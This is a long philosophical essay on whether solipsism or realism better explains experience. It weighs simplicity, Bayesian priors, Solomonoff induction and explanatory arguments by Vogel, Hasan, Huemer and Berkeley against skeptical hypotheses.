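By 2011 Deutsch had come to consider it a misconception that the best explanation is always the simplest. He now said that an explanation should be *hard to vary*, because each of its details helps account for what is observed. In Greek myth, winter comes when the goddess Demeter is sad. This explanation is simple, but it could just as easily explain a winter that came once a week. "My unconscious mind did it" has the same fault, since it would explain a teapot coming out from behind the sofa as well as it explains a cat doing so.

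If Ruth adds that her unconscious mind obeys the laws of physics, her explanation becomes much harder to vary, but only because of the physics. She could replace "my mind" with "God's mind" or "a demon's mind" without changing any of her predictions. Realism may face a similar objection, though. If "physical" means no more than "obeying these laws", calling the world physical doesn't specify what it is made of. If it means more, the extra part may be as easy to replace as "my mind".

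### What makes it one mind

People already believe that their minds do things without their noticing. Ruth may fail to remember an actor's name at dinner and then have it come to her in the bath. She would naturally say that her own mind found the name, because it used her memories to answer a question she had asked. But the tide doesn't use her memories or serve her purposes. If she says that it belongs to her mind because it produces some of her experiences, then the tide as realists describe it would belong to her mind too, and "Only my mind exists" would be true of almost any world she could know about.

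McCarty asks what would make the only mind in the universe the solipsist's own. A narrow solipsist can answer that this mind contains only the experiences she is having. A wide solipsist can't say this, because she thinks her mind also contains her friend, with his own opinions and apparent memories. She needs some other reason to call the whole mind hers rather than his.

The solipsist could give her claim more content by saying that the outer region reflects her personality, as many people think dreams do. She might then expect the weather to follow her moods, or strangers to share her private fears more often than they would by chance. This theory would be a real, testable alternative to realism. But if these predictions failed, she would have to give up the theory or return to a claim that makes no difference to what she expects.

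Wide solipsism also weakens Ruth's original reason for doubting that the cat exists, which was that she knows only her own experiences directly. She isn't directly aware of her unconscious mind either. She inferred that it exists because it would explain her experiences, and a realist can argue that the cat exists in the same way.

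## Whether solipsism is the simpler and more probable hypothesis

Even if Ruth and her friend can both explain her experience, she may prefer her own explanation because it involves only one mind, while his involves billions of people and a universe many light years across. If simpler theories are more likely to be true, this seems to favor her explanation.

In the chapter *The Existence of Matter*, Russell wrote that "every principle of simplicity" supports belief in objects independent of our perceptions. If a cat he sees in different parts of a room were only a set of his experiences, it would have to spring into being each time he saw it in a new place. But he admitted that his argument was "less strong than we could wish".

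Schwitzgebel has replied that a realist who posits the walking cat must also posit a whole universe. Solipsism may leave unexplained some patterns that realism can explain. But the realist's world contains vastly more things, and so more coincidences and more quantities that could have had other values. Solipsism might therefore leave less unexplained in total.

### Things, kinds and descriptions

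Russell and Schwitzgebel disagree partly because they measure simplicity differently. Solipsism is much simpler if we count the things each hypothesis says exist. But scientists rarely object to a theory because it contains too many things of a familiar kind. They don't count it against chemistry, for example, that a glass of water contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules.

We could instead judge simplicity by counting the kinds of thing a hypothesis assumes. In the forum post *An evolutionary defense of solipsism*, Clearbury (2024) recommends solipsism because it assumes one kind of thing and only one example of it. But a materialist who thinks minds are made of matter also believes in one kind of thing, as does an idealist who believes in billions of minds. Counting kinds therefore favors solipsism only over dualism, which holds that mind and matter are both fundamental.

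The blogger Matthew Wang Downing suggests that in 1912 Russell thought a theory complex if it left more to explain, but that by 1914 he was more concerned with avoiding unnecessary entities.

A third measure is description length, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces given data. A short program can produce a million zeros, but any program that produces the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than the full list. By this measure, a whole can be simpler than one of its parts.

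*Does God So Love the Multiverse?*, by the physicist Don Page (2008), gives an example from arithmetic. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number *n*. The estimate is usually too high, but for some enormous values of *n* it is too low. Page considers the values at which the true count exceeds the estimate by a larger ratio than at any smaller *n*. He thinks there are about 10¹⁵⁴ of them, nearly all with more than a thousand binary digits. One sentence can define the whole set, but nobody knew any of its members. Page offered a dollar per binary digit for the first one, which he expected to cost him $1,051.

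Ruth's mind might similarly take more bits to describe than the laws of the universe her friend believes in. So the size of his universe doesn't show that his theory is complex.

### Bayes' rule

We can weigh simplicity against fit with the evidence using Bayes' rule, the same formula used to compare Reichenbach's birds with a direct law between the shadows. The odds between two hypotheses after the evidence equal the ratio of their likelihoods (the probabilities they give to the evidence) multiplied by the ratio of their priors (their probabilities before the evidence).

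Page applies the rule to what Russell called solipsism of the moment. If the theory specifies the present experience completely, it gives that experience a probability of 1, and no likelihood can be higher. But stating the theory means listing every detail of the experience, so Page considers it very complex and gives it a tiny prior. At the other extreme is a theory on which every possible experience is equally probable. It is simple to state but gives the actual experience almost no probability. Page uses invented numbers to show how a theory between these extremes can win:

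| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very specific | 0.0000001 | 1 | 1% |
| In between | 0.001 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Very vague | 0.9989999 | 0.0000001 | 1% |

### Ten thousand bits of experience

Suppose Ruth records 10,000 bits of her experience, enough for a 100-by-100 grid of black or white dots, and a 500-bit law reproduces the record exactly. If each bit in a hypothesis halves its prior probability, the law has a prior of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

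A solipsist without laws says that only her experience exists and that any sequence of bits was as likely as any other. Her hypothesis gives the record a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the same as a particular series of 10,000 coin tosses. Even if we generously set her prior at nearly 1, the odds in favor of the law are:

(1 / 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) × (2⁻⁵⁰⁰ / 1) = 2⁹⁵⁰⁰

This number has 2,860 digits. The law makes up for its low prior after the first 500 bits, and each further bit it predicts doubles the odds in its favor. After 510 bits, those odds are about a thousand to one.

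The solipsist gains nothing by specifying that her experience consists of exactly these 10,000 bits. This raises the likelihood, but her hypothesis then takes about 10,000 bits to state, which gives it a prior of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. She also still can't predict what she will experience next.

The law doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it assigns 90 percent probability to each of its predictions and is right nine times out of ten. The record then has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹⁰, and the law still leads by a factor of 2⁴⁸¹⁰. Ruth's real experience contains far more than 10,000 bits, and much of it is predictable, since most of what she sees at one moment was there a moment before.

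### Giving solipsism the same law

The law in this example describes only what Ruth will experience, so a solipsist can accept it too. Realism and her solipsism then both give the record a probability of 1, so the likelihoods cancel. If she needs *c* extra bits to add that nothing exists outside her mind, realism is 2ᶜ times as probable as her solipsism.

If solipsism takes 10 more bits to state than realism, realism is about a thousand times more probable. If it takes only one more bit, realism is twice as probable. But if realism needs the extra bits, to say that the things the law seems to describe really exist, solipsism is more probable. In either case, the odds stay the same however long the record of experience grows.

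The order in Ruth's experience is therefore overwhelming evidence against a solipsist who says that a teapot was as likely as a cat to come out from behind the sofa. It is not evidence against a solipsist who expects a cat for the same reasons as her friend, or against a demon who would produce exactly the same experiences. We can choose between these hypotheses only by their prior probabilities.

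Scorzato (2016), in *Science and Illusions*, argues that solipsism is the less concise theory because it has to explain what other people report as well as what the solipsist sees. If Ruth's friend says that the cat is in the kitchen and she then finds it there, one real cat explains both his words and what she sees. This is a good objection to a solipsist who uses one law for reports and another for sights. But Ruth can use the same calculation her friend uses to cover both, and say that it describes nothing outside her experience.

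Scorzato also holds that a theory has no scientific value if a more concise theory fits the same evidence. By this rule, one extra bit would be enough to dismiss Ruth's solipsism, whereas by Bayes' rule it only makes her view half as probable as realism. Scorzato grants that people can only estimate how concise a theory is, and nobody could estimate it to the nearest bit.

### Predicting with every program

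The example gave Ruth a law, but in practice she would have to find one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method that considers every possible computer program at once. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the mathematics. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Write the experience so far as a string of bits.
2. Give each program of length *n* a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit.
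3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the record.
4. Predict the next bit by adding up the weights of the remaining programs that output a 1 and of those that output a 0.

Suppose only two programs remain. One is 20 bits long and outputs a 1 next, and the other is 23 bits long and outputs a 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the method gives a probability of 8/9 that the next bit is 1.

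If some computable process generates Ruth's experience, the method's predictions will almost certainly converge on the right probabilities. Sterkenburg also shows how little such a method can lose along the way. Suppose a predictor loses one bit whenever it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and so on. A method that starts by giving the correct law a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ will lose at most 500 bits more than someone who knew the law from the start.

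No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, as Sterkenburg shows by adapting an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program could eventually learn to predict every computable sequence. We could then use it to compute a new sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the program gives a probability of at most 50 percent. The program would never learn to predict this sequence, even though it is computable, which contradicts the assumption. Solomonoff's method is therefore at best an ideal that real predictors approximate.

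### Whether the computed world exists

Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's experience simulates the universe from its beginning, finds her brain and prints what she experiences. While the cat is behind the sofa, the program must keep track of where it is to print a grey patch at the right moment. Ruth's friend will say that this part of the program describes a cat. Ruth can say that it is only a step in a calculation, like a digit carried in a long addition. They can agree on every bit of the program and still disagree about whether there is a cat, because the method assigns probabilities to what Ruth will experience, not to whether the steps in between describe something real.

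An online post, *Solomonoff's solipsism*, claims that Solomonoff induction gives realism a probability of zero because all its hypotheses are one-dimensional sequences. Readers replied that the post confuses the predicted sequence with the model that predicts it. A program might describe an eternal universe and still predict that the sequence will end soon, because the camera supplying it is about to break.

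The author answered that any larger reality was "an extra add-on" to the original method. One reader suspected that a model of the whole universe plus a "you are here" label would be close to the shortest program anyway. This may be right, but it wouldn't show that the universe is real. The author is right that Solomonoff's method doesn't settle whether the computed world exists, but for the same reason it doesn't show that realism is false. Either conclusion requires an added interpretation. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017) offers one when it suggests that the process that computes an observer's probabilities can count as her external world.

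### The cost of finding Ruth

Specifying an observer's place and time in the universe also takes bits. In *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios*, Gabriel Wu estimates that it takes about 60 bits to pick out one second since the universe began, 80 to pick out the Sun from all the stars, and 35 to pick out one human being. He rounds the total of 175 up to 200.

Wu uses this figure to argue that even absurd hypotheses can't be too improbable. His example is that a three-eyed goddess called Beatriz, who has 17 horns, created the universe. The proof goes as follows:

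1. Take the shortest program that computes the universe as scientists describe it.
2. Add 200 bits that point to you at the moment when you are thinking of Beatriz.
3. Have the program read the scenario from your brain and output it.

So any scenario you can think of takes at most 200 more bits to describe than the ordinary view. Wu gives all the universes with a description length of *n* a combined probability of 2⁻ⁿ and divides it equally among as many as 2ⁿ of them. Each universe then has a prior of 2⁻²ⁿ, so 200 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰. Wu concludes that any skeptical scenario you can think of is at least 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ times as likely as the ordinary view. (The last line of the proof has "at most" where the argument needs "at least".) If each universe instead had a prior of 2⁻ⁿ, the bound would be 2⁻²⁰⁰.

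The third step needs more bits than Wu allows. A person who thinks of Beatriz has only a few words or images in mind, so the program needs instructions for turning them into a complete universe. The same instructions could work for every scenario, so there would still be a lower bound, but it would be lower than Wu's. Even 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ is only about one in 10¹²⁰, and Wu doubts that a probability this small should affect anyone's behavior.

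The 200 bits matter more for the comparison between solipsism and realism. Wu's hypotheses describe whole universes. Describing a universe that contains only Ruth's experience might require computing the ordinary universe and then picking her out, so solipsism would need about 200 bits more than realism. Solomonoff's hypotheses have to output Ruth's experience, so realism also needs the bits that pick her out, and solipsism may need almost no more bits than realism.

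Wu leaves the label out of realism because he assumes that a universe either fits the observations or doesn't, and that a universe containing Ruth fits hers. But that universe also contains billions of people with other experiences. Page thinks a theory is poor if our observations would be too rare among all those that would occur if it were true. If we treat Ruth as a random choice from ten billion people, her experience has a likelihood of one in ten billion under realism, a penalty of about 33 bits. Solipsism avoids this penalty because Ruth would be the only person.

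A realist could reject the 33-bit penalty on the grounds that Ruth could not have been anyone else, so nobody chose her at random. Some philosophers instead count one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes a world with ten billion people ten billion times more probable relative to a world with one, which cancels the penalty exactly. But this rule always favors a larger population, and it is unclear how to apply it if the population might be infinite.

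### Whether consciousness favors solipsism

A post on LessWrong argued that people underrate solipsism because they forget what realists have to explain. It compared solipsism with materialism, the view that only matter is fundamental. The author admitted that solipsism has trouble explaining why experience is so orderly and why other people seem so similar to oneself. But a materialist has to believe that moving particles produce feelings such as pain, and nobody has explained how. The author concluded that solipsism has a low likelihood and materialism a low prior, so the two are closer in probability than most people think.

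One reader objected that orderly experiences are a tiny fraction of those a lone mind might have, so a solipsist needs a theory that predicts order without being too complex. A second reader thought such a theory would end up looking almost like materialism in different words. The author mostly accepted this and said the question then was whether it is spookier for matter to produce experience or for a mind to hallucinate an orderly world.

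Readers also disagreed about whether the mystery of consciousness counts against materialism. One imagined handing a laptop to somebody who had never heard of electricity. That person would find it incredible that moving electrons could prove theorems, but they can. The author replied that explaining what a brain does may not explain why having one feels like anything. Another reader pointed out that the longer people look for an explanation without success, the less confident they should be that there is one. The first reader thought this should lower our confidence only slightly, since we know so little about the brain.

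People believe in physics because it explains what they observe. A materialist might say that the feeling of mystery is a mistake the brain makes about itself, but if she also denies that people have experiences at all, she needs some other reason to believe in physics.

A solipsist who borrows the realist's physics doesn't make the program that predicts her experiences much shorter by rejecting matter. The program still has to compute a brain, and it needs a rule matching brain states to experiences, which the realist needs too. The solipsist could leave out that rule if she had a law that predicted experiences without computing a brain, but nobody has found one.

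A solipsist does not have to explain why matter would produce experience. If Ruth thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that it could, materialism takes a penalty of about 10 bits, which might be enough to put solipsism ahead. But the same penalty helps Berkeley's idealism, which has many minds and no matter, just as much, so it gives her no reason to think that there is only one mind, though it may be a reason to doubt materialism.

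### Choosing a language

Description length depends on the programming language. Ruth could invent a language in which the program "1" prints her whole record, and then claim that her experience has a one-bit description. The usual reply is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other by adding a translation program, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in two such languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data.

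Sterkenburg points out that this fixed number can be as large as one likes. If we choose two languages first and then let the record grow, the difference between its description lengths in the two languages becomes negligible compared with the length of the record. But the description length of a particular record can be almost anything if we choose the language afterwards.

If a translation program takes 1,000 bits, then in the worst case the law's lead over lawless solipsism falls from 9,500 bits to 8,500, and Ruth can restore it by collecting more experience. But the same 1,000 bits could turn a 10-bit lead for realism over lawful solipsism into a 990-bit lead for solipsism, and no further experience would change that. So the case against lawless solipsism is fairly secure, but a different choice of language could reverse the result against lawful solipsism.

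Insisting on a simple language would help, but we would need another language to measure how simple it was. Page mentions Deutsch's related point that what seems simple depends on background knowledge, which itself depends on the laws of physics. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog reminded him of Quine's view that a theory may be simple in one conceptual scheme and complex in another. Schwitzgebel agreed and said the case against solipsism would need different grounds.

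Any theory can look simple if we let one symbol, Ξ, stand for all its equations and write the theory as "Ξ = 0". To rule out such rigged languages, Scorzato requires a theory's basic quantities to be directly measurable, within a margin of error. Ξ fails this test because two almost identical states of the world might give it completely different values. We can then compare theories by their shortest acceptable formulations. This requirement disqualifies Ruth's one-bit program, or at least makes it much harder to defend. It doesn't distinguish lawful solipsism from realism, since both can use the same equations and the same instrument readings.

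### Why a shorter description should be likelier

Even with an agreed language, Ruth can ask why a short description is more likely to be true. Part of the answer is that the probabilities of incompatible hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1,000 of them can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. There are infinitely many hypotheses but only finitely many of any given length, so beyond some length every hypothesis must have a probability below 1/1,000. This still allows someone to think a particular 600-bit hypothesis more probable than a particular 500-bit one.

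A better reason is that unnecessary details have alternatives. Suppose someone adds 10 bits to a law to describe a planet that nobody could detect. There are 1,024 ways to fill in those bits, and all fit the evidence equally well. If we have no reason to prefer any of them, each gets 1/1,024 of the law's probability.

"Nothing exists besides my mind" also adds something to the law. But so does "something exists besides my mind", as the law by itself says only what Ruth will experience:

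P(law) = P(law, and only Ruth's mind exists) + P(law, and something else exists)

A realist therefore can't claim to believe only the law while Ruth believes the law and something more. Deutsch would answer that the law explains her experience only if the things it describes exist. That may be a good reason to prefer realism, but it is a claim about what counts as an explanation, which can't be established by counting bits.

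The success of Solomonoff's method doesn't show that short descriptions are more likely to be true either. Sterkenburg argues that the method is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and one can describe the same predictors without mentioning short programs. The method's guarantees also cover only predictions. Ruth may have noticed that simple rules usually keep working, which gives her a reason to trust them, but her friend trusts the same rules.

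### Putting a number on the prior

Christian Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, estimates the prior probability of solipsism without using description length. He calls solipsism simple and parsimonious, and says it has a powerful answer to the question "Why am I me?", which is that there was nobody else to be. He still thinks it improbable, but argues that giving it a probability below one in a billion would be overconfident.

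He allows at least a 10 percent chance that the world is fundamentally very different from how it seems. He assigns most of that to possibilities nobody has thought of, but thinks at least a tenth should go to known ones, which leaves 1 percent for views such as solipsism. He knows of no rival among these views that is vastly more probable than solipsism, and he doubts that thousands of others are equally plausible, so he gives solipsism a reasonable share of the 1 percent. He settles on a probability between one in a billion and one in a hundred.

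In the terms of the earlier example, this puts *c* between about 7 and 30 bits, so few that an unfavorable choice of language would easily cancel them. Tarsney also asked people on social media for their estimates, in a survey he describes as extremely unscientific. The median of the exact answers was one in a hundred, and the highest was one in two. He doesn't think it matters that few people defend solipsism in public, because a real solipsist would have little reason to do so.

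Tarsney's reasoning is more useful to Ruth's friend than to Ruth. Tarsney starts from the common-sense picture of the world, asks how much doubt to allow, and relies partly on the fact that experts disagree about metaphysics. Ruth can't assume that any experts exist. Without them or the common-sense picture, she has no obvious reason to reserve 90 percent of her confidence for a world that contains her friend.

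## Whether the external source is the ordinary physical world

Suppose Ruth loses enough games of chess to convince her that something exists besides her own mind. She gives up solipsism, but she still doesn't know that her cat has a body. A demon, God, a computer or a person made of matter could have chosen the winning moves. Any of them would exist outside her mind and could give her the experience of a cat walking behind a sofa and coming out again.

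Vogel (2019), in *Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?*, illustrates the difficulty with the identical twins Rex and Homer. Someone who sees Homer can't tell by looking that he isn't Rex, because either twin would affect her eyes in the same way. She could ask for his passport. But if a physical cat and a simulated one would affect her in the same way, any further check gives her only another experience that both hypotheses predict. For this reason, Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, treats skepticism as a case in which several theories fit the same data.

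To get from "something exists" to "there is a cat", Ruth needs a reason to think that the source of her experience contains lasting things with roughly the shapes and positions she seems to see. Several philosophers argue that such things explain her experience better than a demon or a computer would. If they are right, their argument also counts against a wide solipsist, because an unconscious mind that produces the experience of a cat has to imitate a cat, just as a computer does.

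### Why a ball acts like a ball

Vogel's best-known target is a skeptical hypothesis that copies the ordinary view point by point. *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (Hasan 2018) describes a version that uses a computer. On the ordinary view, wind comes through a window, chills Ruth's skin and moves a sheet of paper, which she then sees moving. On the computer hypothesis, a "wind" program gives her the same chill and starts a "moving paper" program, which gives her the same visual experience. Every cause in the ordinary view has a counterpart in the computer hypothesis, so nobody can object that the computer hypothesis leaves something out.

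Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, answers that the counterparts do not explain as much. A ball's spherical shape explains why it touches a flat table at a single point and fits through a round hole whichever way up it is. Geometry guarantees this behavior, so no law of nature is needed. The computer file that replaces the ball isn't spherical but has some other property that stands in for roundness, such as a pattern of magnetization on a disk. That pattern doesn't guarantee that the file will act like a ball, so the computer hypothesis needs a further rule that makes files with this pattern act round.

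Vogel makes the same argument about location. He says that two objects can't be in the same place at the same time, whereas two files could share any magnetic property unless a rule prevented it. Hasan doubts that this is a necessary truth, because objects may keep each other out only through forces between their particles. A better example, which Vogel also uses, is the triangle inequality:

distance(*a*, *c*) ≤ distance(*a*, *b*) + distance(*b*, *c*)

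If the sofa is two meters from the door and the door is three meters from the cat's dish, the dish can't be nine meters from the sofa. But a computer can store 2, 3 and 9 as the three distances, so it needs a rule to prevent that.

The rule may not add much complexity. If a programmer stores each object's coordinates and calculates distances from them, the distances between three objects will never come out as 2, 3 and 9, because the usual distance formula always satisfies the inequality. The program needs only that formula, not a separate rule for every shape and pair of objects. Vogel can still say that the ordinary view doesn't need the formula, because real distances obey the inequality whether or not anyone calculates them. His argument then favors realism, but by much less than it first seems to.

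### Being round and looking round

In *Skepticism and elegance*, Gifford (2013) objects that Vogel ignores the difference between having a property and appearing to have it. Ruth's evidence is that the ball looks and feels round. Its shape may explain how it touches the table, but whether it looks round also depends on light, on her eyes and on how her brain produces experience. Geometry guarantees none of this, so realists need extra rules too. Gifford concludes that Vogel's strategy fails.

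Kevin McCain has defended Vogel against this objection. One defense is that both hypotheses have the gap, since the computer hypothesis also has to connect its stand-in for roundness with the experience of seeing something round. If that connection adds the same complexity to both hypotheses, it favors neither, and the computer hypothesis still needs its rule for making the stand-in behave as a round object would.

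A computer would save very few rules by connecting files to experiences directly, without light, eyes or nerves, as a skeptic might propose. Ruth sees nothing when she shuts her eyes, and everything blurs after an optician gives her drops. A program that reproduces these effects has to include counterparts of her eyes and the drops.

Gifford also complained that Vogel's argument, if it worked, would remove doubts that people ought to keep. McCain rejects this complaint as well. Vogel had raised a similar worry about other replies to skepticism, using the example of Duke, who has taken a pill from one of two bottles but can't remember which. One contained aspirin and the other LSD. Duke now seems to see a rabbit hop by. If seeming to see a rabbit were enough to justify believing that one is there, he could conclude that he took the aspirin, which is absurd.

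An argument from explanation can avoid this result, because Duke's memory of the bottles makes a hallucination a good explanation of the rabbit. The same goes for Frank, another of Vogel's characters, who, unlike Ruth, keeps seeming to wake up in a new world and discover that the previous one was unreal. The ordinary view would explain Frank's experience badly, so he would have good reason to doubt it.

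### One dish from several positions

Hasan's version of the argument starts from the shapes in Ruth's visual field. In 1436 the artist Leon Battista Alberti advised painters to treat the canvas as a window and paint the image that would pass through it. To make such an image, Ruth could hold up a pane of glass, close one eye and trace the outlines of what she sees. Each point she traces lies where a straight line from the object to her eye crosses the glass. Hasan calls this image a perspectival projection.

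Suppose the cat's dish is flat, round and 12 centimeters across, and Ruth holds the glass 50 centimeters from her eye, at right angles to her line of sight. The tracing is then about 50 × 12 / d centimeters wide, where d is the distance from her eye to the dish in centimeters. Its height also depends on her viewing angle.

| Where Ruth's eye is | Width on the glass | Height on the glass | Shape |
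|---|---|---|---|
| Directly above, 1 meter away | 6 cm | 6 cm | circle |
| 1 meter away, looking down at 30° | 6 cm | 3 cm | ellipse |
| 2 meters away, looking down at 30° | 3 cm | 1.5 cm | ellipse |
| 2 meters away, level with the dish | 3 cm | 0 cm | line |

She could learn little from one of these views alone. An ellipse 6 centimeters wide and 3 high could also come from an oval dish seen from above. But if she walks round the dish at the same height and distance, a round dish will keep producing the same ellipse, while an oval dish's outline would widen and narrow. Together, the views fit a round dish much better than an oval one.

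Hasan gives a similar example with three lines that meet in a Y. They might be the edges at the corner of a box, or three separate sticks that happen to line up. If Ruth steps to one side, the edges of a box will still meet, but the sticks will no longer line up.

Ruth can't take for granted that she walked or stepped aside, since she knows only that she had experiences like those of moving. But the hypothesis that she moved past a lasting object explains both those experiences and the changing shapes. It would also explain what she sees from a train, where nearby bushes seem to rush past while a distant barn hardly seems to move.

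A computer would need a file for the dish, an input for each position of Ruth's eye, and another file for each view. Hasan argues that if each input produces its own view, the skeptic must posit a long list of separate connections between inputs and views. A realist can use the same relation of projection to explain every view of the dish and of everything else.

But a computer can calculate how an object looks from anywhere instead of working from a list of views. Video games do this by storing the object's coordinates and applying a single formula, so a skeptic can also have one rule for all the views. Her hypothesis is then what the philosopher Laurence BonJour called *digital*, meaning that something represents the ordinary world and uses the representation to produce experience.

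### A demon who imagines a room

A demon could do the same by imagining Ruth's living room. Hasan points out that if the demon imagines it as a space, the distances in it have to obey the triangle inequality, because no room can violate it. So Vogel's argument doesn't work against the demon. McCain tried to rescue the argument by noting that the demon has to choose a plan with a space in it and then keep to the plan, and might have done neither. Hasan replies that the real furniture might also have been arranged differently, and that it too has to stay put.

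Hasan thinks a different added complexity decides the matter against the demon hypothesis. The demon needs an idea of every object that helps to explain Ruth's experience, so believing in one demon is no simpler than believing in millions of physical objects. He also needs a lasting intention to deceive her, and nothing in the living room the realist believes in corresponds to that.

The skeptic could drop the demon's intention and say that the demon's ideas alone cause Ruth's experiences. The skeptic then has trouble explaining why Ruth sees the dish and not the bacteria on it, or a dish in Peru, since the demon has ideas of these too. A realist can say that Ruth sees only what affects her eyes.

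But the skeptic can borrow this explanation by saying that the demon imagines Ruth's eyes and brain too, and that Ruth experiences whatever reaches the imagined brain. This requires a rule connecting brains with experiences, but realists need such a rule as well. The skeptic must still assume that the demon himself exists, in addition to everything he imagines.

BonJour made the related point that all digital explanations succeed only if ordinary objects would have produced Ruth's experience and the demon or computer imitates those objects correctly. The ordinary explanation needs only the first condition. He offered this tentatively, because an all-powerful God could not fail to imitate the objects correctly, and a condition that is certain to hold does not make a hypothesis less probable.

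### What a brain in a vat should expect

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, asks what Ruth should expect to experience if scientists are using a computer to stimulate her brain in a vat. If the hypothesis includes no further detail, she could have any sequence of experiences that a brain can have, and nearly all of these are noise. He makes this argument without counting rules or objects.

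To show what noise looks like, Huemer had a computer give a random color to each dot in a 1,000-by-1,000 grid. With 16.7 million possible colors, the number of possible pictures has more than seven million digits. All 200 of the pictures he made looked like static. He has no doubt that someone could watch such pictures for the rest of her life and never see one that looked like anything. If every sequence of experiences were equally likely, the chance of one as orderly as Ruth's would be practically zero.

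A skeptic will object that the scientists don't choose at random. Huemer agrees that their aims matter more, but he thinks few of the aims they might have would lead to a life like Ruth's. They might want to give the brain pleasure, make it laugh, teach it virtue or show it only purple. Their equipment would also have to run without noticeable delays or breakdowns, and their enormous program without noticeable bugs, whereas Huemer says he can't write even a hundred lines of code without making mistakes.

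The skeptic can build all this into her hypothesis by saying that the scientists wanted to simulate an ordinary life and did so perfectly. This *narrow* hypothesis predicts orderly experience with certainty, but it pays for the prediction with a lower prior:

P(narrow) = P(broad) × P(orderly experience | broad)

If a brain in a vat had one chance in a million of having orderly experience, the hypothesis that someone is a brain in a vat with orderly experience would start out a million times less probable than the hypothesis that they are a brain in a vat. By Bayes' rule, the skeptic gains nothing by narrowing the hypothesis in this way.

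Realists also have to assume some order, because an accurate view of a chaotic world would look like static too. Huemer accepts this and adds the assumption that physical objects last and obey laws. The skeptic needs the same assumption, because a brain, a vat and a computer are also lasting objects that obey laws. Given that assumption, someone who perceives the objects around her will have orderly experiences, while a brain in a vat still might not.

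This reply is less effective against the demon hypothesis, because a demon needs no vat. Huemer compares that hypothesis to the theory of an imaginary rival of Newton, who says that God moves the planets directly and happens to choose the orbits that gravity would produce. God could have chosen other orbits, or kept to these until some day and then stopped, so the actual orbits hardly support the rival's theory. Similarly, the experience of seeing a cat hardly supports the demon hypothesis, since the demon could have produced the experience of seeing a teapot instead.

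Huemer's argument depends on dividing the possibilities reasonably. Suppose someone takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds between 50 and 100 miles an hour are equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers the second answer because the speed causes the duration. Similarly, he prefers to count the scientists' possible aims rather than the brain's possible experiences, and he says that a skeptic who wants a different result has to propose a better division.

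She could propose one in which the scientists have no plans for Ruth. They enter some simple laws of physics and let the program run until creatures with brains evolve in it. The experiences of those creatures would be about as orderly as the laws. Huemer doesn't discuss this case, but he says that if an unusual theory predicted experiences like ours and few others, he would take it seriously, as astronomers took Copernicus seriously, and would no longer call it a skeptical theory.

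### Whether the better explanation is more likely to be true

Vogel and Hasan assume that a better explanation is more likely to be true. Van Fraassen denied this in 1980. He thought that people value simplicity and explanatory power because of their own interests. If Ruth cares most about one kind of question, that gives her no reason to think that a theory that answers more of those questions is more likely to be true. Similarly, the world may not be simple even if she prefers simple theories.

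Beebe (2017), in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*, replies that skeptics rely on explanatory merit themselves. Suppose a zoo visitor believes that the striped animal in front of her is a zebra. She would be wrong if it were a lion, but that possibility doesn't worry her. The possibility that it is a mule disguised as a zebra might worry her, because it would explain the stripes.

A skeptical hypothesis can be compatible with what a person believes. Beebe repeats G. E. Moore's story about a Duke of Devonshire who dreamt that he was speaking in the House of Lords and woke up to find that he was. While asleep, he correctly believed that he was speaking, but he didn't know it. According to Beebe, a skeptical hypothesis has force when it explains a person's evidence, explains how she could fail to know what she believes, and competes with the ordinary explanation.

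This is a good answer to anyone who uses the possibility of a demon to unsettle Ruth and then says that explanatory merit doesn't matter. It is less effective against van Fraassen, whose objection doesn't need a demon. Even if a hypothesis is worth considering because it would explain the evidence, it doesn't follow that the best explanation is probably true. But if Ruth rejects explanation as a guide, she will also find it hard to keep her conclusion that something exists outside her mind, because she reached it by the same kind of reasoning.

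In *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, Reynolds agrees with Beebe that skeptical hypotheses persuade people by explaining things, but thinks this misleads people into treating beliefs about what they see as inferences to the best explanation. Reynolds holds that perception justifies these beliefs without any inference, so on this view Ruth never had to show that a cat explains her experience better than a demon does. Like Pryor's defense of Moore's argument about his hands, this may be right about most people, but Ruth began by setting aside everything she seemed to perceive about the world.

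### God instead of matter

Berkeley thought the source of his involuntary experiences was God, not matter. He knew from his own imagination that minds can produce ideas. He noted that even people who believed in matter admitted they could not explain how matter would produce them.

On Berkeley's view, what scientists call laws of nature are the regular ways in which God gives people experiences. God causes both the fire Ruth sees and the pain she feels when she gets too close. The fire warns her of the pain but doesn't cause it.

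In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers calls Berkeley's theory at least a cousin of the evil-demon hypothesis, although Berkeley thought it left people's ordinary beliefs true. Berkeley's God has no intention to deceive, so Hasan's objection to the demon doesn't apply to him. But God still needs some intention to give Ruth and her friend matching experiences, and the physical world has nothing like that intention.

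Berkeley also had an answer to the objection that God could have willed anything. If experience follows rules, people can foresee what will happen and plan their lives, and a good God would want them to be able to. Huemer thinks this kind of reply is reasonable. It gives the theory some real predictions, but makes it harder to explain why a good God allows so much suffering. Berkeley thought some pain was necessary for our well-being, and that apparent defects in nature came from God following simple, general rules.

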